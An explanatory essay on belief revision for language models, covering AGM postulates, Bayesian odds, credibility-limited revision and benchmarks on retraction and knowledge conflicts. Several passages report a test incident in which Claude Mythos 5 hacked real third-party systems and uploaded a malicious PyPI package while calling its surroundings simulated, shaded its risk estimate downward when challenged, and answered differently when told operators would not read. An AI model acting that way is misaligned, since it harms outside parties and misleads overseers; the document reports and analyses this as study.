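# How an AI model should update on evidence that contradicts its priors: AGM revision, Jeffrey conditioning and source-reliability models

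## What happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of what it learns is information about the world, which is stored in its numerical weights and which it uses to answer questions. The model also gets information from its prompt, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far, and often web pages or the output of software tools. When the prompt supports one answer and the model's trained knowledge supports another, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. They call it in-context updating when text in the prompt changes the model's answer, or the probability it gives an answer, without changing the weights.

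Logicians and philosophers studied how far a reasoner should change its beliefs in response to contrary evidence long before language models existed. Three of their theories are precise enough to apply to a model. AGM belief revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, treats beliefs as yes-or-no and gives rules for adding a new sentence without contradiction. Jeffrey conditioning works with probabilities and covers evidence that leaves a claim uncertain. Bayesian models of source reliability treat a report as evidence about both the claim and its source.

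### Glue on pizza and a simulated internet

In May 2024 Google began showing users in the United States AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from search results. The summaries advised some people who wanted to stop cheese sliding off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (quoted in Roytburg (2024), *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* traced the recipe to a decade-old joke on Reddit. Google's post *AI Overviews* attributed the advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, and the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported Google's reply that these were "isolated examples". Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, write that the model behind the summary knew better. That is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration and did not measure it.

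Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the opposite error in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. The error occurred in tests where a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret string. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and in four incidents Claude models broke into the systems of real third parties. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, while still calling its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning.

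Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from that run, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly read the evidence that way in 1% of its actions. In 72% it took the outputs for part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. An internal research model, which had spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, showed a smaller gap, with 66% in isolation and 31% during the run. The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5 because nobody asked it the question during the run. That explains the 27% of actions in which it did not address the question, but not the 72% in which it took the outputs for simulated ones.

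Misreading the evidence was only part of the problem. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, after editing the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45%. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and no theory of belief will fix it, because a model can update its beliefs correctly and still act wrongly.

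The same product can disregard an accurate source and repeat a false one. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes an AI Overview that denied the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death directly above a headline about it, and another that repeated a story about a hot-dog-eating championship that a journalist had made up and posted on a website the day before. An instruction to trust all search results more would have helped in the first case but not the second, and might have made such hoaxes easier.

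### Where a prior comes from

A model's prior for a claim is the probability it gives the claim before it reads the new evidence. The priors in the glue case and the simulation case have different origins, which affects how much the new evidence should change them.

Knowledge from training is the familiar kind of prior. It can be very reliable, as with the fact that glue is not food, but it can also be outdated or simply poor. Pham and Tran asked one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, questions from a knowledge-graph benchmark without giving it any context. It got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong, so an answer from its memory to questions like these deserves roughly 50% confidence.

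Instructions give a model another kind of prior. When a developer writes "You have no internet access", the model has good reason to start from that premise, since developers usually know things about the set-up that the model cannot inspect. But the premise is still a claim of fact and can be false, unlike a stipulation such as "assume, for this story, that the sea is green", which no observation could contradict. In the Anthropic incidents, the new evidence contradicted the premise in the prompt but fit what Mythos 5 had learned in training, which was enough for it to recognise the outputs of real systems.

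A model's own earlier answer also acts as a prior, though with much less justification. The answer may summarize reasoning that is no longer in view, in which case it deserves some weight, but the fact that the model gave it adds nothing further. Yet Anthropic's replays suggest that a model gives weight to a course of action merely because it is already following it. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing in its context was a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, but in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic suspects that the same "momentum effect" influenced how the model read the evidence. This is a conjecture, because a reminder about scope is an instruction rather than evidence.

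### In what sense a model has beliefs

To say that a model has priors is to assume that it has something like degrees of belief. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a language model is, strictly, a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. Shanahan finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, but thinks the word fits better as people build more elaborate systems on such a function, starting with chatbots. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The paper acknowledges that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

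Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer could infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. For highly capable models, the number was useful for prediction. The three standards require belief only in this thin sense, as a quantity that can be inferred from some answers and used to predict others, which implies nothing about consciousness.

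*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition p using the model's possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" The credence is the total probability of all replies that amount to yes, divided by the total probability of all replies that amount to either yes or no. For example, if a model is asked whether a certain ferry now leaves from pier 5 and gives 0.06 to yes, 0.54 to no and 0.40 to evasions, its credence is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1.

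This definition does not require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether they should depends on how the model was trained. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are instead judged by how well they help predict the training text. That text is full of contradictions, so a norm of coherence would interfere with the model's only task. If developers then train the model for truthfulness, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters judge true, they give its states a new function, and norms of coherence then apply.

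The step from truthfulness to coherent probabilities rests on a result of the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the claim that pier 5 is right and 0.6 to its negation. Its score is the sum of the squared distances of each credence from the truth, where lower is better. Whichever pier is right, the model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, but it would have scored 0.50 if it had given 0.5 to each claim. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the truth is, so a system that aims at truth has reason to avoid incoherence before it knows any of the answers.

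The argument has weaknesses, some of which Hofweber and colleagues point out themselves. Human raters reward what they believe is true, which may not be true. The definition also covers only the beliefs a model expresses when asked, and these can change with how the question is put. In Anthropic's follow-up questions, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary form and 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Measuring a model's prior therefore requires keeping the wording and the apparent audience fixed.

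Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. The changes of belief they discuss come from outside, through further training or direct editing of the weights. In-context updating, by contrast, leaves the weights fixed, and one can compare the model's credence with and without a document in the prompt. A model that probes a network and reads the replies also seems to have something much like evidence. Their doubt is much weaker for such systems, though it still applies to a bare model completing text.

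### Bayes's rule and the ferry

The running example is the ferry, which leaves from either pier 2 or pier 5. Let H be the claim "the ferry now leaves from pier 5". The model's prior for H is 0.1, and then a source in the prompt states H. Let K be the related claim "the ticket office is at pier 5", which the model gives a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.05 if H is false. K's prior probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The source does not mention the ticket office, so K shows how a change in one belief ought to spread to others.

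Bayes's rule gives the new probability of H most simply in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds of H after the report = odds of H before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the ferry example, H starts at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. If the source would say "pier 5" with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, the likelihood ratio is 9, the odds become even, and the model should now give H a probability of 0.5. A ratio of 3 would instead raise the probability to 0.25, and a ratio of 36 would raise it to 0.8. A ratio of 1 should leave it at 0.1.

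Mythos 5 handled that last case badly. When an interviewer asked it for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. The interviewer pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. Mythos 5 then lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2%, or less. The question gave it no new evidence about the target, so it should not have changed its estimate.

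Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The log-odds of H start at about −2.2 (in natural logarithms), a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 adds 2.2, and a second, independent report of the same strength adds another 2.2, which brings the probability to 0.9. The same arithmetic shows how long a false premise should survive. If a prompt justifies a probability of 0.999 that the surroundings are a simulation, the log-odds are 6.9. Each independent observation that is only twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation subtracts 0.69. Ten such observations bring the probability down to about 0.5, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

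That sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten replies from one server are weaker evidence than ten from unrelated servers, and copies of a report add no evidence beyond the original. For example, Roytburg relays a finding by The Verge that Google's summary later repeated the glue advice, with a citation to a news article about the blunder.

Pham and Tran describe a knowledge conflict with the same sum. The log-odds that the context is right and the model is wrong equal a prior, which reflects how often contexts are right in that setting, plus any evidence that distinguishes the two sources. The size of the disagreement doesn't count as such evidence. But AdaCAD, a method for generating answers, pushes the model harder toward the context the more the two disagree. When the open model Llama-3.1-8B was given wrong contexts for questions it had answered correctly by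 itself, it gave wrong answers for 70% of them with AdaCAD, compared with 20% when it simply read the context.

These calculations are only useful if the probabilities that go into them are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the claims a model gives a probability of 0.1 are true. Calibration is a property of many judgements together, and a model can be calibrated without being informative. A model that gave every ferry the average probability of a pier change would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a passenger tell which ferries were more likely to change piers.

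### What a usable standard needs

We can apply four tests to a standard for how a model should update. The first is whether someone can specify its inputs. Bayes's rule needs a prior, which we can estimate from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and a likelihood ratio, which an experimenter can set by stating how often the source is right. The likelihood ratio is much harder to determine on the open web. Requiring only that a source be "credible" doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to determine how reliable the source is.

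The standard must also give a definite target, so that two people who apply it to the same inputs get the same result. "Move from 0.1 to 0.5" meets this requirement, and so does "now believe H", though the latter may have other faults. "Weigh the evidence carefully" is too vague because two people could follow it and reach different results.

A test of how models handle such contradictions must penalise both stubbornness and gullibility. This rules out the simplest policies, which are always to follow the context or always to follow memory. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, a model that always repeats its context averages 0.8 when nine contexts in ten are right and −0.4 when three in ten are. Pham and Tran prove that the score of any rule that ignores how often contexts are right is a straight line in that share, while the best attainable score is a convex curve that never falls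 below the line. They also tested thirteen existing methods. With Qwen, those that followed the context or left the choice implicit scored between 64 and 72 (out of 100) on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that put memory first avoided those large negative scores, but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was right.

Last, the standard should judge an update by the support available at the time. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) treat a model's deference to a user's false claim as updating that gives the claim too much weight. They adopt this principle because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. The model that went to 0.5 on a likelihood ratio of 9 made no mistake, even if the ferry turns out to leave from pier 2. Going to 0.99 on the same report would be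 a mistake even if the ferry is at pier 5. Outcomes still matter over many claims. If claims that a model puts at 0.5 come true nine times in ten, its priors or likelihood ratios need correcting.

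## What does AGM belief revision demand?

Beliefs in AGM are yes-or-no, so the model in the ferry example starts by simply believing that the ferry leaves from pier 2. Before they developed the theory together, Alchourrón and Makinson worked on changes to legal codes, and Gärdenfors worked on conditional sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the subject.

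### Belief sets and how they change

A belief set is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them. If it contains "the ferry leaves from pier 2" and "pier 2 has no lift", it also contains "the ferry leaves from a pier with no lift". No real reasoner draws every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the belief set as what a reasoner is committed to believing, including consequences it hasn't worked out.

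Write B for a belief set, p for a sentence and ¬p for its negation. AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, B + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, B ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. It adds nothing.
- Revision, B ∗ p, adds p and removes as much as consistency requires.

A source that withdraws a claim without replacing it calls for contraction, a case that *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines in prompted models. A source that contradicts a belief calls for revision, which the Levi identity builds from the other two operations:

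B ∗ p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p

AGM revision first removes what contradicts the input, then adds the input. The order matters because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A belief set that added "pier 5" while still holding "pier 2" would contain every sentence, so you couldn't tell from it what to repair.

### The eight postulates

AGM gives eight postulates that every rational revision must satisfy, but it doesn't prescribe a single method of revision. In the table, Cn(X) is everything that follows from X, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

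| Postulate | In symbols | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | B∗p = Cn(B∗p) | Believing premises but not their consequences |
| Success | p ∈ B∗p | Refusing the input |
| Inclusion | B∗p ⊆ B+p | Adding anything that does not follow from the old beliefs plus the input |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ B, then B+p ⊆ B∗p | Dropping a belief when the input is compatible with the old ones |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is B∗p | Ending in contradiction, unless the input contradicts itself |
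| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, B∗p = B∗q | Letting the wording decide the result |
| Superexpansion | B∗(p∧q) ⊆ (B∗p)+q | Concluding more from "p and q" than from revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ B∗p, then (B∗p)+q ⊆ B∗(p∧q) | Concluding less from "p and q" than that, when q is compatible with B∗p |

The last two postulates concern inputs that combine several claims. Suppose one message says that the ferry leaves from pier 5 and sails at nine. If a nine o'clock sailing is compatible with what the model would believe after revising by "pier 5" alone, then revising by the whole message must produce the same beliefs as revising by "pier 5" and simply adding the time.

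Inclusion and vacuity do not constrain revision when the input p contradicts an old belief. Vacuity does not apply in that case, and inclusion rules nothing out because B + p contains every sentence. The postulates are therefore strictest when p is consistent with the old beliefs and none of them has to be given up.

### Which beliefs go?

Suppose a reasoner believes p and q and then learns that at least one of them is false. It could keep p, keep q or keep neither, and the AGM postulates don't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and explanation. The reasoner gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it would normally give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature.

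In 1988, Adam Grove modelled belief revision using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The worlds in which all the reasoner's beliefs are true are at the centre, and the others lie in spheres around them, with less plausible worlds further out. After revising by p, the reasoner believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where p is true. Grove proved that the revisions definable this way are exactly those that satisfy the eight postulates.

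In the ferry example four worlds matter. The probabilities given earlier supply one possible ranking, though Delgrande et al. (2025) show that revision based on probabilities satisfies AGM only under certain conditions:

1. The ferry leaves from pier 2 and the ticket office is not at pier 5 (0.855).
2. The ferry leaves from pier 5 and the office is there too (0.08).
3. The ferry leaves from pier 2 and the office is at pier 5 (0.045).
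4. The ferry leaves from pier 5 and the office is not there (0.02).

The model begins by believing what is true in world 1. It then reads H, "the ferry now leaves from pier 5". Contraction adds world 2, the most plausible world in which H is true, to the worlds the model considers possible. The model now believes only what is true in both, namely that the office is at pier 5 if and only if the ferry leaves from there. Expansion by H then rules out world 1. The model has dropped "pier 2" and now believes that the ferry leaves from pier 5 and that the ticket office is there too, although the source mentioned only the ferry.

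A model that thought ticket offices hardly ever move might rank world 4 above world 2. It would also accept H but would keep believing that the office is somewhere else. Both results satisfy all eight postulates, so much of the outcome depends on the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts.

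The AGM postulates are too weak to guarantee minimal change, though they are often described that way. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) discusses amnesic revision, which ranks every world outside the centre as equally plausible. A model using this rule would satisfy every AGM postulate, yet on reading H it would keep H and its consequences and forget everything else, including the length of the crossing and the capital of France.

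### Must a model believe whatever it reads?

The success postulate requires the model to believe "pier 5" whoever said it. The harbour master's report and a passenger's joke are the same input, because B ∗ p has no term for the source. A model that applied AGM to search results would have had to believe the Reddit joke about glue.

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern make the objection with the example of a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not give up her theory after one trial, though repeated trials may persuade her, and her caution does not look irrational.

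One defence is that revision starts only once the reasoner has accepted the input. Gärdenfors understood the theory this way, and on this reading the success postulate is trivially true. But the theory then doesn't cover the decision to accept, which Friedman and Halpern note depends in complicated ways on what the reasoner already believes. When a model reads a page that contradicts its training, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether to accept the new claim.

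A model can also choose a safer input. For an unreliable sensor, Friedman and Halpern suggest separating what it shows, which the reasoner can take as known, from the state of the world. A model could likewise revise by "the page states that the ferry leaves from pier 5", which it can accept without risk. Whether it then believes H depends on whether the page is right in the most plausible worlds containing such a page. I think this is the best way to save success, but it leaves reliability entirely to the plausibility ranking, where AGM gives the least help.

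*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) offers a more general defence: AGM describes rational revision, so real cases that break a postulate do not refute it. This defence covers people who are careless or stubborn, but not the scientist at Pisa, whose caution is reasonable.

### Revision that can refuse an input

Many logicians have dropped the success postulate instead, and call the result non-prioritised revision because new information gets no priority for being new. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner has a protected core of beliefs and accepts an input only if it is consistent with that core. A model with "glue is not food" in its core would have rejected the recipe, but it could never correct a mistake in the core.

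Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa introduced in 2001, uses a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the reasoner revises by p in the AGM way. If not, its beliefs stay as they were. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, sets out six postulates for it. Writing ⊛ for the operation and ∨ for "or", they are:

- Relative success: p ∈ B⊛p, or B⊛p = B. The reasoner accepts the input or changes nothing.
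- Vacuity: if B+p is consistent, B⊛p = B+p. It accepts any input that is compatible with its beliefs.
- Strong consistency: B⊛p is always consistent, so it refuses a self-contradictory input.
- Syntax independence: logically equivalent inputs give the same result.
- If p ∈ B⊛p and q follows from p, then q ∈ B⊛q. A reasoner that would accept a claim would also accept any weaker claim that the first implies.
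- B⊛(p∨q) equals B⊛p, B⊛q, or the beliefs that B⊛p and B⊛q share.

This removes the demand for complete deference only when there is a conflict. Vacuity still requires a model with no opinion about the pier to believe the first stranger who names one. C also contains sentences rather than sources, so "pier 5" is credible or not regardless of who asserts it. Each source could have its own C, but deciding which sentences belong in it would again require knowing how reliable the source is.

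A reasonable person who hears a half-credible report often stops being sure of their earlier belief without accepting the report. Two-level credibility-limited revision allows for this. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, define it with a high and a low set of credible sentences. The reasoner revises normally by a sentence in the high set and ignores a sentence in neither. For a sentence p in the low set, the result is (B∗p) ∩ B, the old beliefs that revision by p would have kept. This equals contraction by ¬p.

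In the ferry example, a middling report takes the model only halfway through the Levi identity. The model no longer believes "pier 2" and does not yet believe "pier 5", but it still believes that the office is at pier 5 if and only if the ferry leaves from there. It should answer that it does not know which pier is right. If it then learns that the office is at pier 5, it can conclude that the ferry leaves from there too.

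Because contraction can now be the final result, an old dispute about it matters. The recovery postulate, B ⊆ (B÷p)+p, requires that a reasoner who gives up p and then regains it also regains every other belief it lost. That seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in her pocket. But suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then confirms that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the only source for those details is the novel. Logicians have avoided this by revising only a base of independently held beliefs, which does not include all their consequences. They have not yet found a satisfactory contraction for full belief sets without recovery. The dispute makes no difference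 to a completed revision. When the model gives up "pier 2", recovery requires it to keep each old belief q in the weaker form "pier 5 or q", but all of these follow anyway once it adds "pier 5".

### When a second message contradicts the first

The eight postulates cover a single revision. They constrain what the model believes after reading p, but not how it then ranks the remaining worlds, and it needs that ranking to revise on the next message, q. If q is compatible with B∗p, the postulates require the result to be B∗(p∧q). If q contradicts B∗p, they place almost no limit on how the first message affects the outcome.

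Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more postulates. A belief state S is a ranking of worlds together with the beliefs it determines, and S∗p∗q is the state after reading p and then q.

- C1: if q implies p, S∗p∗q and S∗q contain the same beliefs. A more specific message makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- C2: if q implies ¬p, S∗p∗q and S∗q contain the same beliefs. A message that contradicts an earlier one cancels it.
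- C3: if the model would believe p after reading q alone, it also believes p after reading p and then q.
- C4: if the model would not believe ¬p after reading q alone, it does not believe ¬p after reading p and then q.

All four postulates follow from how reading p changes the plausibility ranking of worlds. The order among worlds where p is true stays the same, as does the order among worlds where p is false, and a world where p is true never becomes less plausible relative to one where p is false. Freund and Lehmann showed that C2 contradicts AGM if the result of revision depends only on the belief set and the input, so the postulates require the full ranking.

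Suppose the model receives the message "pier 5" and then the message "pier 2". C2 requires it to hold the beliefs it would have had after "pier 2" alone. It already believed "pier 2" before either message, so it returns to its original beliefs, including those about the ticket office. If the messages arrive in the opposite order, it ends up believing "pier 5". In both cases the model believes the later message, even if the earlier one came from the harbour master and the later one from the joker.

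C2 can also cancel too much. In an example from *Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012), a reliable source reports that Alice and Bob both went to a party, and it later turns out that Alice did not. If the report was a single conjunction and the listener had no earlier view about either guest, C2 makes the listener stop believing that Bob went. Delgrande and Jin do not think this refutes C2, since a source that was wrong about Alice may also be unreliable about Bob. They propose also allowing revision by a set of separate sentences, so that a reasoner can give up one sentence and keep the others. A model faces the same choice when one claim on a long web page proves false, and logic alone does not determine whether the error discredits the rest of the page.

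The four postulates can also allow a model to drop too many beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl describe an animal that looks like a bird and, up close, is clearly red. An expert then reports that it is not a bird. Under some rules that satisfy all four postulates, the model stops believing that the animal is red, although its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. Jin and Thielscher add an independence postulate to prevent this. If reading q alone would not lead the model to believe ¬p, then after reading p and then q it still believes p. The expert's report alone would not lead the model to believe that the animal is not red, so the model still believes that it is red.

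### Four pass-or-fail tests

An experimenter can test whether a prompted model satisfies the AGM postulates, but must first convert the model's answers into yes-or-no beliefs, for example by counting a claim as believed when the model's credence in it is above a fixed threshold. The choice of threshold can determine whether the model passes.

| Test | Procedure | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
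| Success | Ask which pier the ferry uses, supply H, and ask again | It now answers "pier 5" |
| Consistency | After H, ask separate copies whether the ferry leaves from pier 5 and whether it leaves from pier 2 | It does not say yes to both |
| Keeping other beliefs | Before and after H, ask about matters the pier does not affect, such as the length of the crossing | Its answers stay the same |
| Equivalent wordings | Tell one copy "the ferry leaves from pier 5 and sails at nine" and another the same two facts in reverse order | Both copies answer every follow-up question alike |

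A model that repeats whatever it reads always satisfies success. The test is therefore fair only when the prompt makes clear that the model should accept the input, for instance by saying that the notice is correct. Otherwise, relative success is the better criterion. It requires the model either to answer "pier 5" or to leave all its answers unchanged. A model that keeps "pier 2" but changes its answer for the ticket office to pier 5 because of H fails both criteria. So does a model that answers "I don't know", although two-level revision would allow that answer when the source is moderately reliable.

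When H contradicts what the model believed, the test of whether it keeps its other beliefs is stricter than AGM, because an amnesic model would fail the test without violating any postulate. The experimenter has to decide in advance which beliefs H should leave unchanged. The ticket office is a bad choice because the right answer depends on the ranking.

Even an input compatible with all of someone's beliefs can indirectly lead her to give one up. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* describes someone who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Told that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she gives up her beliefs about both men's nationalities but keeps the one about Satie. She then hears that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, which is compatible with everything she still believes, and gives up her belief about Satie too. This violates vacuity, but it seems sensible because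 all three could be Italian. The problem doesn't arise for beliefs about questions unconnected to the input.

The test of equivalent wordings requires two versions that are equivalent by logic alone. "The ferry leaves from pier 5" and "the ferry does not leave from pier 2" do not qualify, because they are equivalent only for a model that believes there are no other piers.

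## Do language models give up and keep the right beliefs?

Most tests of yes-or-no belief revision in prompts are small puzzles whose right answer an experimenter can work out. Few follow the AGM postulates closely, so a model can fail a test without violating any postulate, and one test would mark a model down for obeying AGM.

### An early test with a third premise

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) built Belief-R, the set of multiple-choice questions in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, from a task that psychologists had long used with people. The model first reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late in the library. It then reads a third premise. If the premise is that she will study late there if the library stays open, the right answer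 becomes "she may or may not", since the library might be shut. If the premise is that she will study late there if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion should stand, because textbooks are only another reason to go. Human annotators judged which third premises called for a change, and Wilie and colleagues kept the questions on which at least four of five agreed.

"Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning" tested about 30 models and reported that those that did well when an update was needed typically did worse when it was not. Its figures for the eight largest models support this trade-off only loosely. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest when the answer should change (35%) and lowest when it should stand (37%). But Claude 3 Sonnet beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on both counts, and a prompt to plan before answering raised both of Mixtral's scores. The figures show more clearly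 that the models revise too rarely. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 87% of the questions where the conclusion should stand and 17% of those where it should change, an average of 52%, compared with 50% for a model that never revised anything.

All these models are long out of date, but the test's design still matters because it conflicts with AGM. Taken literally, the premise about opening hours contradicts nothing the model believes. Vacuity then requires the model to keep the first two premises, and closure requires it to keep their conclusion, so "she will study late" is the AGM answer in both halves of the test. Reading the new premise as "only if the library stays open" doesn't change that answer, because the model could then infer that the library will be open. To reach "may or may not", the model has to treat the first premise as a rule with unstated exceptions. That is a sensible way to read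 ordinary English, but it depends on knowledge about libraries and conversation, which no AGM postulate covers.

### When a reason goes but the answer stays

Suppose a model believes that the ferry leaves from pier 5 because a notice and the timetable both list pier 5. If the harbour office withdraws the notice, the model should keep that belief because the timetable still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi tested this kind of case in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, using ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

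In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one item, candidate A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In the paired version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

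Similar pairs were built from three existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a list of premises. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the ten models, with and without a brief written explanation before the final answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
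|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The 46.7% is an average of very different models. When B should have stayed the answer, OLMo-3-7B was right 0.2% of the time, Qwen3-14B 17.1% and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. OLMo-3-7B was also right 98.9% of the time when the answer should have changed, as would be expected if it removed B and picked the better of the other two. Some of the written explanations show this mistake. In one item, two Gemma models chose a candidate with 774 points as the highest scorer, although the candidate who had just lost priority had 837. So part of the failure may come from models misreading "withdraw" as removing the candidate as well as the priority.

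The other tasks also have confounds. In FOLIO, whenever the answer should change, it changes to "Unknown". The models did better on those questions (81.3%) than on the original ones (63.1%), so they may have tended to say "Unknown" after any withdrawal. In ProofWriter, the models got barely half the questions right before anything was withdrawn, so its later scores don't separate poor deduction from poor revision.

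Instructions helped the models little. In a trial with five of them, the most effective instructions told the model to judge from the remaining evidence. Averaged over the four tasks, these instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same and by 1.9 points when it should change. Generic advice to be careful added 1.4 points when the answer should stay the same. These gains are uncertain because the first answers in the comparison runs, which had no instructions, were generated separately.

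A model might also go wrong because its earlier answer distracts it. Park, Lim and Choi tested this by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, from the last token of the prompt to that answer. On the priority task, accuracy when B should stay rose by only 0.9 points. Blocking attention to the original evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. The earlier answer seems to do little harm here, although it could still influence the last token through the text in between.

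Training worked much better than instructions. Park, Lim and Choi fine-tuned five models on correct answers to each task, adjusting a small set of added weights. When the answer should stay the same, accuracy rose by between 31.5 and 53.2 points, depending on the task, and Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. Little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on the priority task alone raised the corresponding scores by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's FOLIO score by 10.8. The models seem to have learned mostly how each puzzle works.

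AGM does not settle whether these answers are right. In a ProofWriter example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. After the experimenter withdraws "Anne is blue", a sensible reasoner still believes that she is quiet. But the postulates for contraction also allow a reasoner to give up both the belief that she is kind and the belief that she is quiet. If the experimenter withdraws both "blue" and "kind", the right answer is "Unknown", yet an AGM reasoner may still believe that Anne is quiet. As Almeida and Casals point out, a belief set does not mark which beliefs the reasoner derived from others, so it does not show that the belief that Anne is quiet has lost its support.

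The priority task fits AGM even less well. When the answer changes from B to A, the model acquires a new belief, and contraction never adds beliefs. The model also has to assume that nobody else has priority. These tests fit a belief base better, where the model keeps a list of premises, deletes the withdrawn ones and works out what follows from the rest.

### Keeping track of what the evidence allows

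Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, made the whole belief state visible. In their BeliefTrack benchmark the model has a fixed list of hypotheses and must say after each message which of them the evidence still allows. In one of its two puzzles the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose there are three candidates: the numbers ascend, their sum exceeds 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. The messages might run as follows:

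- "3, 8, 1" breaks the hidden rule. This eliminates the sum rule, since the numbers add up to 12.
- "4, 5, 6" fits the hidden rule. Both remaining candidates predict this, so the list should stay the same.
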